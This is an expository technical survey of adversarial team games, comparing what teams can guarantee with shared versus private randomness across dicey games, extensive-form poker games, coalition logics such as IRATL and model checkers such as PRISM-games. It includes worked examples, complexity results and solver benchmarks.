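Valizadeh and Gohari also study a player whose only random source is partly visible to the opponent. In a long repeated game, the player's best average payoff depends only on the source's conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the source remains to the opponent. A source that produces two fair bits per round and leaks one is as good as a source that produces one secret bit per round. Knowing what has leaked does not improve the player's best average payoff in the long run.

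An unnoticed leak can leave a team worse off than if it had no shared randomness. Suppose the opponent has learned Ada and Bertrand's shared bit with probability ℓ. If Ada and Bertrand follow the bit, they win a single round of pennies with probability (1 − ℓ)/2, because an opponent who knows the bit says the opposite. Private coins guarantee 1/4, so following the shared bit is better only if ℓ is below 1/2.

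### What Newman's theorem says about teams

In communication complexity, two parties each hold part of an input and exchange messages to answer a yes-or-no question about all of it. *Private vs. Common Random Bits in Communication Complexity* (Newman, 1991) shows that if the input has n bits, the parties can replace any random string they both see with about log n shared bits, with a slightly higher chance of error. One party can generate these bits with private coins and send them to the other, so parties with only private coins need only about log n more bits of communication than parties who share a random string.

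The reduction to a few shared bits also works for a one-round team game, with the opponent's action taking the place of the input. A team with shared randomness acts as a single player, so by Lipton and Young's theorem it can pick at random from a short list of about (ln k)/(2ε²) joint actions, where k is the number of opponent actions and ε is the error the team accepts. If the opponent has a million actions and the team accepts an error of 0.1, a list of 691 joint actions is enough, and ten shared bits can select from up to 1,024.

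An error of 0.1 is far too large in games with small guarantees. In matching pennies with a million actions per player, sharing randomness guarantees a win probability of only one in a million, and any list that leaves out an action guarantees nothing. Longer games also require more shared bits. An opponent's plan specifies an action for every history, and the number of histories can grow exponentially with the number of rounds. When it does, the shared bits required by the same calculation grow roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

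Newman's other step, replacing the shared bits with private ones, does not work for these teams. It requires one member to send the results of private coin tosses to the others without the opponent seeing them, and a team that could do this during play would already have a source of shared randomness.

Private coins are also a poor substitute for shared ones when two parties cannot talk to each other. Suppose each sends a single message to a referee, who has to decide whether their n-bit inputs are equal. Newman and Szegedy prove in *Public vs. private coin flips in one round communication games* that with private coins the messages must be at least on the order of √n bits long. With shared coins, both parties can pick the same random set of positions and send only whether their input has an odd or even number of ones there. If the inputs differ, the answers differ half the time, so ten such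 tests miss a difference less than 0.1% of the time, however long the inputs are. The parties need few shared bits even here. According to *On the Role of Shared Randomness in Simultaneous Communication* (2015), log n plus a constant are enough, without longer messages.

### A separate die for every pair

In the models so far, either all members see a random bit or only one does. *Dicey Games*, by Brice and colleagues, allows any group of members to share a random source. Each source is modelled as a die that produces a random number between 0 and 1, which only the members of that group see.

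The main example adds a third member, Claude, to team matching pennies. The three members guarantee 1/8 with private dice and 1/2 with one die they all see. If only Ada and Bertrand share a die, they can always make the same call, which guarantees the team 1/4.

Now suppose each pair has its own die, so each member sees two dice and nobody sees all three. Under one natural rule, a member says heads if the two numbers they see add up to at most 1. The team's chance of winning under this rule is 1/4, not 1/6 as Brice and colleagues state. All three members say heads if every die shows at most 1/2, which has probability 1/8, or if one die shows 1/2 + s for some s > 0 and the other two show at most 1/2 − s, which adds another 1/8. By symmetry, all three say tails with probability 1/4 as well. The rule is therefore no better than using a single pair's die.

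The best rule is to say heads only if both dice show more than a certain number α. All three members then say heads if all three dice are above α, which has probability (1 − α)³. They all say tails if at least two dice are at or below α, because a single low die is invisible to one of them. This has probability 3α² − 2α³. The opponent will choose whichever call is less likely, so the team makes the two probabilities equal:

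(1 − α)³ = 3α² − 2α³,

which simplifies to

α³ − 3α + 1 = 0.

The solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.3473, and the team wins with probability about 0.2781. Three separate dice therefore add only about 0.03 to the winning probability that one pair's die guarantees.

### Slicing a strategy

A proof that no rule beats 0.2781 must cover every way of turning two numbers into a call, including rules with very irregular boundaries. Brice and colleagues first show that each die only needs to work like a biased coin.

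For any team strategy and any one of the dice, let f(x) be the probability that all three members say heads when that die shows x, and let g(x) be the probability that they all say tails. Each x gives a point (f(x), g(x)) in the plane, and the team's overall probabilities are an average of these points. By Carathéodory's theorem, this average can also be written as a weighted average of at most three of the points.

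Moving up and to the right from the average leads to a point on an edge of the triangle. Both probabilities are at least as high there, and the point is a mixture of only two of the original ones. Suppose these two come from the numbers x₁ and x₂, with weights λ and 1 − λ. The members who see the die act as if it had shown x₁ whenever it shows at most λ, and as if it had shown x₂ otherwise.

Doing this for each die in turn gives a strategy that is at least as good and divides each die's range into two intervals. Each member then makes a call in only four situations, so the team has 4,096 possible combinations of rules. For each combination, only the three cut-off points are unknown. Brice and colleagues used the solver Z3 to find the maximum over all combinations, which is the root of the cubic above.

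The argument works for every one-round game. If the opponent has k actions, each number on a die gives a point with k coordinates, one for the team's payoff against each action. Some optimal strategy then divides each die's range into at most k intervals. Brice and colleagues call this a k-grid strategy. If the team has a single die that everyone sees, each interval corresponds to one joint action, so the team again needs at most k joint actions. *Newman's theorem via Carathéodory* (Li, Lavasani and Shakerinava, 2024) also uses Carathéodory's theorem, along with an approximate version, to give a short proof of Newman's result.

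### Larger teams use few of their dice

With four members and a die for each pair, the best strategy splits the team into two pairs and needs no cut-off rule. The two members of each pair use their shared die to make the same call, and the team ignores the other four dice. With five members, two form a pair and the other three use the cut-off rule, so the team uses only four of its ten dice.

Brice and colleagues conjecture that this pattern continues: a team with an even number of members should split into pairs, and a team with an odd number should split into one group of three and the rest pairs. They have verified this for teams of up to seven members.

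| Members | Private dice only | A die for each pair | One die for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.278 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.139 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.070 | 0.5 |

If the conjecture is right, a team of ten with 45 dice, one for each pair, would use only five of them and win with probability 1/32. That is much better than 1/1,024 with private dice, but a single die that everyone sees would guarantee 1/2.

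### How hard is it to find the best plan?

Grid strategies make the search finite, but it can still be very large. A member who sees d dice needs an action for each of kᵈ combinations of intervals. If the member sees ten dice and the opponent has four actions, there are more than a million combinations.

Brice and colleagues show that the non-strict threshold problem for one-round dicey games is in EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. Their algorithm guesses an action for every combination of intervals, then checks whether suitable cut-off points exist by solving a system of polynomial inequalities. Every dicey game has a best strategy that takes at most exponentially many bits to describe, so an algorithm can also compute the team's exact value with exponential memory.

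The problem is also NEXP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers have certificates that an algorithm can check in exponential time. Unlike NP-hardness, this rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without relying on any unproved assumption. These results apply to games whose payoffs are given as a list of if-then rules, which can be much shorter than a full table.

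The proof starts from a logical formula with two kinds of variables. The x variables can take any combination of true and false. Each y variable must follow a rule that depends only on certain x variables. The question is whether some choice of rules makes the formula true for every combination of x values.

In the corresponding game, each variable is a team member. Each x member has a die that determines whether it calls "true" or "false", and each y member sees only the dice of the x variables on which it may depend. The opponent can check that an x member calls "true" exactly half the time, or it can check one clause of the formula. The team can guarantee a payoff of 1 only if the y members have rules that satisfy every clause for every combination of x values. Finding the best plan is hard here because each y member must choose a call for every combination of dice it sees.

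The problem is easier if each member sees only a few dice. Brice and colleagues place this case in NP^∃R, the class of problems that an NP algorithm can solve if it can also ask questions in ∃R. The case is still ∃R-hard, because it includes the earlier case of two members with private dice. They state the upper bound for any team whose members each see few dice. Their proof works if the total number of dice is fixed, but otherwise its system of inequalities can grow exponentially with the size of the team, because it has a term for every combination of intervals across all the dice.

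### Who should get which die?

In another version of the problem, a designer chooses who sees each die, subject to a limit on how many members can share it. The same complexity bounds apply. The problem stays in EXPSPACE because an algorithm can try every allocation in turn, reusing the same memory.

Letting the team choose how to allocate the dice does not make the problem easier, because a game can force a particular allocation. To prove NEXP-hardness, Brice and colleagues give every member of the logical game a third action. The opponent can test whether an x member and all the y members who depend on it take this action together a third of the time. These members can pass the test only if they share a die, so the team has to allocate the dice as the formula requires.

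In matching pennies, suppose each team member can see only one die. A team split into g groups, each with its own die, then acts like g members with private coins and wins with probability 1/2ᵍ. The designer should therefore use as few groups as possible, whatever their sizes. For example, a team of four guarantees a win probability of 1/4 whether it splits into two pairs or into a group of three and a single member.

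## Is a jointly drawn plan enough when members see different things?

So far, every member has seen the same states. In many games, each player also has private information, as partners in a card game do. Members can still use a shared random source to coordinate their actions, but they cannot learn from it what the others have seen.

Theorists usually describe such games as trees, called extensive-form games. Play starts at the root, and at each node one player or chance picks a branch, until play reaches a leaf with a payoff. An information set is a group of nodes that the player moving there cannot tell apart. For example, a player who cannot see a partner's cards has one information set for all the hands the partner might hold. A plan consists of one action for each of a player's information sets, and a joint plan is a set of plans, one per member.

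Celli and Gatti (2017), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, compare three settings:

- With communication during play, members privately report what they see to a mediator, who recommends actions to them.
- With ex ante coordination, the members draw a joint plan at random before play, without the opponent seeing it, and cannot communicate afterwards.
- With neither, each member has only private coins.

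Ex ante coordination is as good as a shared random source during play, because the members can make all their shared draws in advance.

### What a shared coin can and cannot pass on

Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, give a game in which a jointly drawn plan is enough. Chance picks heads or tails, and only Ada sees which. She calls out "heads" or "tails" in public, and then Bertrand and the opponent each guess what chance picked. The team wins if Bertrand is right and the opponent is wrong.

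With private coins, the opponent learns as much from Ada's call as Bertrand does. Suppose that after her call, chance's pick is heads with probability p, and Bertrand guesses heads with probability q. The team wins with probability pq if the opponent guesses tails and (1 − p)(1 − q) if the opponent guesses heads. These are the formulas from team matching pennies, so the team can guarantee only 1/4.

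If Ada and Bertrand share a coin, they can use it to encode her call. When it shows heads, Ada tells the truth, and when it shows tails, she says the opposite and Bertrand reverses what he hears. Bertrand is then always right, while the opponent learns nothing from the call and is wrong half the time, so the guarantee rises to 1/2. Secret communication could not raise it further, because the opponent can always guess by tossing a coin.

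The code works because Ada can act on what she has seen. In Celli and Gatti's spy game, she sees the opponent pick one of m actions but has no move of her own, and Bertrand, who sees nothing, has to name that action. The team always wins if it can communicate, but a jointly drawn plan can guarantee only a 1/m chance of winning, because a draw made before play cannot depend on what the opponent will do.

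If m is 1,000, the tree has a million leaves, and the lack of communication cuts the guarantee from 1 to 0.001. In general, it divides the guarantee by the square root of the number of leaves.

A larger team can lose even more if it has only private coins. Suppose the team consists of a spy and nine others, who must all match the opponent's choice between two actions. The team can guarantee 1 with communication, 1/2 with a jointly drawn plan and 1/512 with private coins, even though the game tree has only 1,024 leaves.

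The losses were much smaller in Celli and Gatti's experiments with random games. With three players and about 2,000 leaves, communication raised the guarantee by a factor of less than 2 on average, compared with 45 in the spy game of that size. However, the payoffs were again spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes a large ratio unlikely.

Farina, Celli and colleagues (2018), in *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games*, work out exactly what a jointly drawn plan can do in a small tree. Ada sees whether the opponent goes left or right and then acts. Bertrand chooses between two actions, E and F, without seeing either move. The plan can link Bertrand's action to Ada's in any way the team likes, with one restriction:

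P(Bertrand plays E after left) = P(Bertrand plays E after right).

### Why convexity does not make the plan easy to find

Every strategy gives the team a list of probabilities, one for playing towards each leaf. Farina and colleagues prove that, with a jointly drawn plan, a team can produce exactly the averages of the lists it can produce with private coins. The set of lists possible with a jointly drawn plan is therefore convex, so the minimax theorem holds again and it no longer matters which side commits first. A linear program can find the best distribution over joint plans, but it has one variable for each plan, and the number of plans can grow exponentially with the size of the tree.

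A team can face a harder problem even when it has fewer plans to choose from. Suppose two team members, Ada and Bertrand, each have two actions and ten possible observations. They have 2²⁰ joint plans, or about a million. If they could pool their observations, they would have 4¹⁰⁰ plans, according to a formula in Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games*. The pooled problem is still easier, because the team can choose its actions separately for each pair of observations. Without pooling, Bertrand has to choose an action that suits everything Ada might have seen.

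A game built from a logical formula shows how hard it can be to compute a team's best chance of winning. The game starts with a random clause of the formula, such as "x or not y". Ada sees the clause and names one of its variables. Bertrand hears only the variable and answers "true" or "false", and the team wins if his answer makes the clause true. The team would always win if Bertrand could see the clause. Because he can't, he has to give the same answer for x whichever clause it came from, so his plan assigns a fixed truth value to each variable. The team's best chance of winning is therefore the largest share of clauses that any assignment can satisfy, which is NP-hard to compute. The game has no opponent, and random bits, shared or private, don't improve the team's best chance.

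Celli and Gatti prove that even approximating the team's best reply to a fixed opponent is hard, and that it gets harder as game trees get deeper. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than about 26% of the best payoff on trees of depth 30.

When teammates can communicate during play, by contrast, Celli and Gatti find the best strategy in polynomial time. The team then acts as a single player who never forgets anything. For such a player, the probability of reaching a decision equals the sum of the probabilities of reaching it and then taking each action. These conditions are linear, and there are about as many of them as decisions. A team with a jointly drawn plan also acts as a single player, but one who forgets things, such as Ada's cards when it is Bertrand's turn.

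Convexity seems to help when both sides are teams. Carminati and colleagues prove that with jointly drawn plans, a polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can compute the value. With private coins, the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even if a tiny error is allowed. Σ₂ᴾ is the class of questions of the form "is there a choice that withstands every reply?", and most theorists expect it to be harder. Against a single opponent with a perfect memory, both versions are NP-complete.

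### How algorithms find a plan to draw

Celli and Gatti show that the team has an optimal distribution over joint plans that uses no more plans than the opponent has sequences of moves. Their algorithm therefore uses column generation, starting with only a few joint plans. At each step, it solves the linear program for the plans it has, finds the joint plan that would do best against the opponent's resulting strategy, and adds that plan. It stops when no new plan would improve the result. Within an hour, it could solve random games with more than 2,000 leaves, compared with more than 16,000 when the members could communicate.

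Farina and colleagues rebuild the game so that the team becomes a single player with perfect memory. This player picks a complete plan for one member at the root, then chooses the other member's moves as the game goes along. The team and the opponent each repeatedly play a best response to the other's average past strategy, and these averages converge to an optimal pair.

The slowest step in column generation is finding the next joint plan. Zhang, An and Černý (2020), in *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games*, speed it up by letting one member randomise while the others follow fixed plans. Suppose Ada plays towards a certain leaf with probability p, and b is 1 if Bertrand's plan allows that leaf and 0 if it does not. The team's contribution to reaching the leaf is w = pb, and the linear conditions

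0 ≤ w ≤ b and 0 ≤ p − w ≤ 1 − b

describe this product exactly. If b is 1 they force w to equal p, and if b is 0 they force w to be 0. If Bertrand could randomise too, b could be a fraction and the conditions would no longer determine w.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three-player Kuhn poker, a small poker game in which each player holds one card. With six card ranks, their algorithm took 2 seconds, while Celli and Gatti's had not finished after five hours. With ten ranks, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm took 5 seconds, and a column-generation algorithm by Farina and colleagues took 59 minutes.

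Shared randomness also helps in a game that was not designed to make private coins do badly. With twelve ranks, a team of two has an expected payoff of −0.014 with a jointly drawn plan and −0.055 with private coins. The best distribution the algorithm found used only ten plans, so the colluders need to share at most one secret choice from a list of ten.

Carminati and colleagues instead imagine a coordinator who sees only public information. Suppose Ada holds a jack, a queen or a king. The coordinator does not know which, so it gives her an instruction for every card, such as "bet with a king and pass otherwise". It then learns from her action whether she has the king. The coordinator never forgets anything, so standard methods for two-player games work. Nobody has to play this role during the game, because the members draw the coordinator's whole strategy beforehand and each then works out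 the instructions alone.

Because an instruction has to cover every card, there can be a great many of them. Three-player Kuhn poker with eight ranks has a tree of 8,401 nodes, but the coordinator's version has about 618 million. Many of these nodes differ only in how play reached them, while the coordinator's belief about the cards is the same. Carminati and colleagues merge such nodes into what they call a team belief DAG (directed acyclic graph), which has about 15.6 million edges in this game. In general, the number of edges is at most

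N(b + 1)ᵏ⁺¹,

where N is the number of nodes in the original tree and b is the largest number of actions at any decision. The number k measures how much the members' private information can differ. Here it is 16, for eight possible cards in each of two hands.

The method therefore works best when members know most of what their teammates know. In a version of Leduc poker, k is only 4, although the game tree has 1.3 million nodes. The new method solved it in less than a minute, while column generation had not finished after six hours. In Kuhn poker with twelve ranks, k is 24, and the new method ran out of memory, while column generation solved the game in 1.4 seconds.

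Carminati and colleagues also give a reason to think that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth. They assume that no algorithm can decide whether a graph has a clique of c vertices in time f(c) times a polynomial in the size of the graph, for any function f. Under that assumption, no algorithm can solve these games in time f(k) times a polynomial in the size of the tree, for any function f.

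For games too large for any of these methods, Liu and colleagues train team members one after another, so that each can adapt to those trained before it. In games including a football simulator, opponents could exploit the resulting teams less than they could exploit teams trained with the best earlier method. This is evidence of better play but does not guarantee that the strategies are close to optimal.

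### Planning without an opponent

The coordinator comes from research on teams without an opponent. The standard model there is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (decentralised POMDP), in which a team acts over multiple rounds in a world whose state its members may not fully see. Each member gets its own observations, and all share the same reward.

Shared random bits are again useless without an opponent who responds. Even in this setting, deciding whether a team can achieve a given expected reward within a fixed number of rounds is NEXP-complete, as Brice and colleagues note in *Limit-sure Winning*. If two members could share every observation immediately, they would face a single agent's problem, which is in PSPACE.

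The difficulty comes from the number of observation histories a member might have. With two possible observations per round, a member who acts ten times, starting before the first observation, can face 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different histories. A plan needs an action for each of them, so with two actions there are 2¹⁰²³ plans per member. Similar questions about game trees are only NP-complete because the tree lists every history, which already makes the input exponentially longer.

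In the games of Brice and colleagues, the team members see everything but struggle because they have only private coins to use against their opponent. In a decentralised POMDP, where members see different things, they would struggle even with a perfect shared coin.

### When private observations supply a shared secret

Private information can also help a team that has no shared coin. If two partners both see a card that the opponent cannot, they can use it as a secret source of randomness. Past play can serve the same purpose, as in Valizadeh and Gohari's repeated games, where both team members have the same record of their past actions. Such records can be useful even when they differ between members.

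Suppose Ada makes some practice calls before a round of team matching pennies, choosing each by a private coin toss. Bertrand watches through a poor camera and misreads 10% of her calls. The opponent has a worse camera and misreads 30%. All the errors are independent.

With one practice call, Ada can repeat her call in the real round while Bertrand says what he thinks it was. The opponent's best response is to say the opposite of what it saw. The team wins if the opponent misread the call and Bertrand did not, which has probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, barely better than the 0.25 that private coins guarantee.

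The team does better with three practice calls. Ada now says heads in the real round if she made an odd number of practice calls of "heads", and tails otherwise. Bertrand does the same with the calls he thinks he saw. He is right if he misread an even number of them, which has probability

(1 + 0.8³)/2 = 0.756.

The opponent is wrong if it misread an odd number, which has probability

(1 − 0.4³)/2 = 0.468.

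The team wins if both happen, so its guarantee is about 0.354. Combining calls increases everyone's errors, but the opponent's accuracy falls faster than Bertrand's. With four calls the guarantee falls slightly, to 0.343, and with very many it returns to 1/4 because Bertrand is then only guessing too.

If Bertrand's camera is even slightly better than the opponent's, some number of practice calls raises the guarantee above 1/4. If the two cameras are equally good, this method never does better than private coins. With one practice call and a 30% error rate for both cameras, it guarantees only 0.21.

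## What do planning and verification tools compute?

Engineers usually compute a team's guarantee with a model checker, a program that determines whether a model has a given property, and they often have it construct the strategies too. PRISM-games, the most prominent model checker for stochastic games, treats a team as a single player. For the sliding door, it would report that the robots can win with probability 1, although they can guarantee only 1/3 with private coins.

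### How coalition logics describe a team

Users write their questions to a model checker in a formal logic. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) has formulas such as

⟨⟨Ada, Bertrand⟩⟩ ◇ won,

which means that Ada and Bertrand have strategies that eventually lead to the state "won", whatever everyone else does. ATL considers only deterministic strategies, so it makes no difference whether the players share random bits.

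PRISM-games uses rPATL, a version of ATL with probabilities and rewards. Its designers first defined rPATL for turn-based games, in which only one player moves at a time. Merging a team into one player is harmless in these games because the team's members never have to choose simultaneously. Version 3.0 of the tool added concurrent games, in which they do have to choose simultaneously, according to the PRISM website.

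*Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) gives the theory behind that version. It evaluates each formula about a team in a "coalition game", where one player picks a joint action for the whole team and a second player picks one for everybody else. In every state and at every step of value iteration, a linear program finds the merged player's best distribution over joint actions, without requiring it to be a product of separate distributions for each member.

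Take team matching pennies and the formula

⟨⟨Ada, Bertrand⟩⟩ P≥0.4 ◇ won,

which adds that the team must win with probability at least 0.4. The formula is true in the coalition game, whose value is 1/2, but Ada and Bertrand can guarantee only 1/4 with private coins. Kwiatkowska and colleagues state the merger openly, so the tool answers correctly for its own logic. The danger is that a user takes the answer as a promise about components that run separately.

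PRISM-games also relies on the most a team can guarantee being equal to the least the other players can hold it to. With private coins, Ada and Bertrand can guarantee only 1/4, while their opponent can hold them to no less than 1/2. A tool for such teams therefore cannot answer a question about the team by solving the opponent's side of the game.

Merging the team's members into one player affects only teams in which at least two members must randomise at the same time. It changes nothing for a team of one, or for a team that can reach its goal with a deterministic plan, for example when it must stay safe with probability 1. Merging the opponents does not matter either, because they already know the team's strategy when they respond.

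### Definitions that do not match their proofs

Some papers define teams with individual randomness and then analyse teams with shared randomness. In 2007, Chen and Lu introduced the logic PATL in *Probabilistic Alternating-Time Temporal Logic and Model Checking Algorithm*. They define a coalition's strategy as a family of randomised strategies, one for each member. To check a formula, however, they build a two-player game in which the coalition picks a joint move. They justify this by saying that any coalition strategy "can be decomposed" into strategies for the individual players.

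That is true of coalition strategies as they define them, but the merged player also has strategies that do not decompose, such as playing "both heads" half the time and "both tails" otherwise. The formula about Ada and Bertrand is therefore false under the definition, but the algorithm returns "true".

The later logic in *Probabilistic Alternating-Time µ-Calculus* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) has the same mismatch. Its definition multiplies the members' probabilities, but the paper checks a coalition's single step by linear programming. For members with private coins, that step is the one-round threshold problem, which is ∃R-complete when the team has to win with probability at least t.

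Song and colleagues conclude that model checking for their logic is in UP ∩ co-UP, a class of problems whose "yes" and "no" answers both have short certificates. If this held for the definition as written, every problem in NP would have short certificates for its "no" answers too, which most theorists doubt. The linear program is correct when randomness is shared, so the simplest repair is to change the definition to allow it.

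That repair would be natural in their main application, where the players include treatments such as radiation and chemotherapy, which act on a network of genes. A single physician can choose all the treatments together, so nobody needs to coordinate separate random choices.

Brice and colleagues point out both mismatches in a footnote to *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* and suggest that they may be inadvertent. They add that later papers inherited the ambiguity, since the results all seem to assume shared randomness but only some of the definitions allow it. Anyone applying such a result to agents that randomise separately has to check whether its proof relies on shared randomness.

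### Individually Randomised ATL

To remove the ambiguity, the same paper introduces Individually Randomised ATL (IRATL), in which every statement about a coalition specifies the kind of randomness. One of its formulas, written on a single line, is

⟨⟨robot 1, robot 2⟩⟩ (ind, >0.3) ◇ goal.

The formula means that robots 1 and 2 have a team strategy, with individual randomness, that reaches the goal with probability greater than 0.3 against every strategy of the other players. In the sliding door example, this is true because the robots can guarantee a probability of 1/3, but it would be false with 0.4 in place of 0.3. If we allow shared randomness by changing "ind" to "sh", the formula is true even when "almost", for almost-sure winning, replaces the threshold.

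Formulas can also contain other formulas. With the symbol □ for "always", a designer can ask whether the robots can, with probability 1, stay forever in states from which they can reach the goal with probability greater than 0.3. An algorithm starts with the innermost formula, marks the states where it is true, and uses them as the target or safe states of the formula that contains it.

The qualitative part of IRATL leaves out numerical thresholds and keeps sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning. In *Limit-sure Winning*, Brice and colleagues prove that checking formulas of this kind is Pᴺᴾ-complete. Pᴺᴾ contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an NP oracle. Here the algorithm queries the oracle at most once for each pair of state and subformula.

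Checking a formula is probably not in NP, because the formula can also require that a team *cannot* win with probability 1, and nobody knows a short certificate for that. The hardness proof reduces from a chain of satisfiability problems in which each problem may depend on the answers to earlier ones. The problem stays this hard even for teams of two and games without chance moves. If every coalition in the formula has shared randomness, the check takes polynomial time.

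For formulas with probability thresholds, the March paper gives an algorithm that uses polynomial memory for part of the logic. That part excludes formulas that combine individual randomness with either "at least t" or staying safe with probability more than t.

Probabilistic Strategy Logic can express individual randomness because it has a separate variable for each player's strategy. But checking its formulas is undecidable in general. Even with memoryless strategies, the best known algorithm for the easiest known fragment that covers these team games needs exponential space.

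### How the new solvers work

According to Brice and colleagues, no existing tool directly supports teams with individual randomness. They therefore wrote a prototype, which they presented at the CAV conference in July 2026. It offers several ways to compute what a team can guarantee:

- ETR-Direct writes the entire game as one ∃R formula. It tries different thresholds by binary search, and the solver Z3 checks each one.
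- VI-ETR uses value iteration and has Z3 solve the one-round game in every state at each step.
- VI-OPT also uses value iteration, but solves the one-round games with a local optimiser.
- VI-Hybrid takes the local optimiser's answer and asks Z3 whether the team can do noticeably better. If it can, Z3 searches for the best value.

The local optimiser follows the slopes of the constraints until it reaches a point that seems impossible to improve, which may be far from the best one. Suppose Ada and Bertrand both always say heads, which guarantees them nothing. If each starts saying tails with a small probability δ, the guarantee rises only to δ². The slope at the starting point is zero, so a search that begins there can stop at once.

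The team can play any probabilities the optimiser finds, so the optimiser's results are lower bounds on the team's value, apart from numerical rounding. In a safety analysis, an underestimate is better than an overestimate because it cannot lead to a guarantee that the team is unable to meet.

Brice and colleagues tested the solvers on three kinds of game, with a limit of 600 seconds per run:

- In pursuit with rendezvous, the members try to meet at one node of a graph before a pursuer catches any of them. If the pursuer arrives at the meeting point at the same time, the team loses.
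- In robot coordination, two robots cross a grid without colliding while the opponent controls the wind. After every round, the game ends in a loss with probability 1/2.
- In radio jamming, two sensors have to send all their packets over a few channels. The team loses if the opponent jams a channel in use or if both sensors choose the same one.

ETR-Direct did not find the value of any of the 16 games with private coins. VI-ETR and VI-Hybrid each finished six. VI-Hybrid was often much faster than VI-ETR, taking 2 seconds instead of 35 on a pursuit game with 125 states. VI-OPT finished all 16 games, each in about 10 seconds or less.

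### What sharing is worth in these games

The table shows some of the reported values. "Exact steps" means Z3 solved every one-round game to within 0.0001, and "local search" means the figure comes only from VI-OPT.

| Game | Private coins | Method for private coins | Shared randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, 2 members, 27 states | 0.290 | exact steps | 0.500 |
| Pursuit, 2 members, 64 states, 4,096 transitions | 0.300 | local search | 0.750 |
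| Pursuit, 2 members, 64 states, 729 transitions | 0.296 | exact steps | 1.000 |
| Pursuit, 3 members, 256 states | 0.075 | local search | 0.750 |
| Robots, 16 states | 0.293 | exact steps | 0.324 |
| Robots, 36 states | 0.113 | local search | 0.115 |
| Robots, 144 states | 0.004 | local search | 0.011 |
| Radio, 2 channels, 1 packet each | 0.250 | exact steps | 0.250 |
| Radio, 4 channels, 6 packets each | 0.024 | local search | 0.032 |

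Sharing random bits matters most in the pursuit games, where the team members have to be in the same place and the pursuer must not be able to predict where. It raises the team's guarantee from 0.290 to 0.500 in the smallest game and from 0.296 to 1 in another.

In the games simple enough to check by hand, VI-OPT does not always come very close to the exact values, although Brice and colleagues write that it consistently does.

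In the pursuit game with 4,096 transitions, the graph has four nodes and everyone can move from any node to any other. With shared randomness, the members go to the same random node and avoid the pursuer with probability 3/4. With private coins, if each member picks a node at random in every round, the two meet safely with probability 3/16 wherever the pursuer goes, and the pursuer catches at least one of them with probability 7/16. Otherwise the game continues. The members therefore win with probability 3/10, which is the value VI-OPT returns.

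With three members on the same graph, random play gives a 3/64 chance of meeting safely in each round and a 37/64 chance of capture. The team therefore wins with probability 3/40, or 0.075, which again matches VI-OPT's figure. But the members do better if they agree on two of the four nodes and each toss a fair coin to choose between them. If the pursuer goes to one of the two, all three members are at the other with probability 1/8. If the pursuer goes elsewhere, the team's chance is higher. The team can therefore guarantee a winning probability of at least 0.125, so VI-OPT's figure is 40% too low.

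The guarantees of 3/10 and 1/8 are the best possible. If all the members replace their separate probabilities with the team's average, their chance of meeting at any given node does not fall, and the pursuer's chance of catching someone there does not rise. A pursuer who then goes to the team's most likely node limits a two-member team to 3/10 and a three-member team to 1/8. Sharing random bits therefore improves a three-member team's guarantee by a factor of six, rather than the factor of ten that the table suggests.

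In the radio games, by contrast, the sensors lose nothing by having only private random bits, because they can take turns. One sends a packet on a randomly chosen channel while the other waits, so only the sender has to randomise. With four channels, each packet gets past the jammer with probability 3/4, and all twelve get through with probability (3/4)¹², or about 0.032. This equals the value with shared randomness, so the lower figure of 0.024 is entirely due to the local optimiser's error. The same calculation gives the shared-randomness value in all six radio games.

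Robot coordination lies in between. In the smallest game, the robots lose about a tenth of their winning probability without shared randomness. VI-OPT alone would overstate this loss, because it found only 0.274 for private coins instead of 0.293. No exact figure exists for the game with 144 states, so the difference between 0.004 and 0.011 may come from the lack of shared randomness, from the optimiser, or from both.

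### When should value iteration stop?

Even with exact steps, value iteration has no reliable stopping rule for these teams. The prototype stops when no state's value changes by more than 0.0001 in a step, which does not guarantee that the result is within 0.0001 of the true value.

In the pursuit game whose shared value is 1, VI-OPT and VI-Hybrid stopped after 100 steps at 0.990. This fits an error of about 1/n after n steps. At that rate, each new step adds about 1/n², so step 100 adds only about 0.0001 while the error is still 0.01. ETR-Direct found the correct value for the shared version of this game in half a second, which was its only success.

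PRISM-games has the same weakness. Kwiatkowska and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence test cannot guarantee a given accuracy. For two-player games, Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025) provide bounded value iteration in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*. The algorithm computes lower and upper bounds that approach the value, and it can stop once they are close enough.

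Brice and colleagues leave a similar method for teams with private coins to future work. Starting value iteration from 1 instead of 0 does not give the upper bound, because the values at the sliding door would stay at 1 forever.

Until such a method exists, the shared value can serve as an upper bound, since shared randomness never hurts a team. The true value then lies between the value of the best private plan found so far and the shared value. The difference between two results of ordinary value iteration gives no such guarantee, because both results may be too low.

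### Is almost-sure winning slower to check?

To check whether a team can win with probability 1, the prototype builds a formula about supports and levels and passes it to a SAT solver. Brice and colleagues ran it on seven further pursuit games, with and without shared randomness.

| States | Team can win almost surely? | Private coins (seconds) | Shared randomness (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | no | 0.02 | 0.02 |
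| 64 | yes | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 125 | no | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 216 | yes | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 512 | yes | 5.26 | 8.46 |
| 1,000 | no | 20.54 | 19.93 |
| 1,728 | no | 93.70 | 58.45 |

The answers were the same in both settings for every game. These runs therefore include no game that a team can win almost surely with a shared coin but not without one, although the sliding door is such a game.

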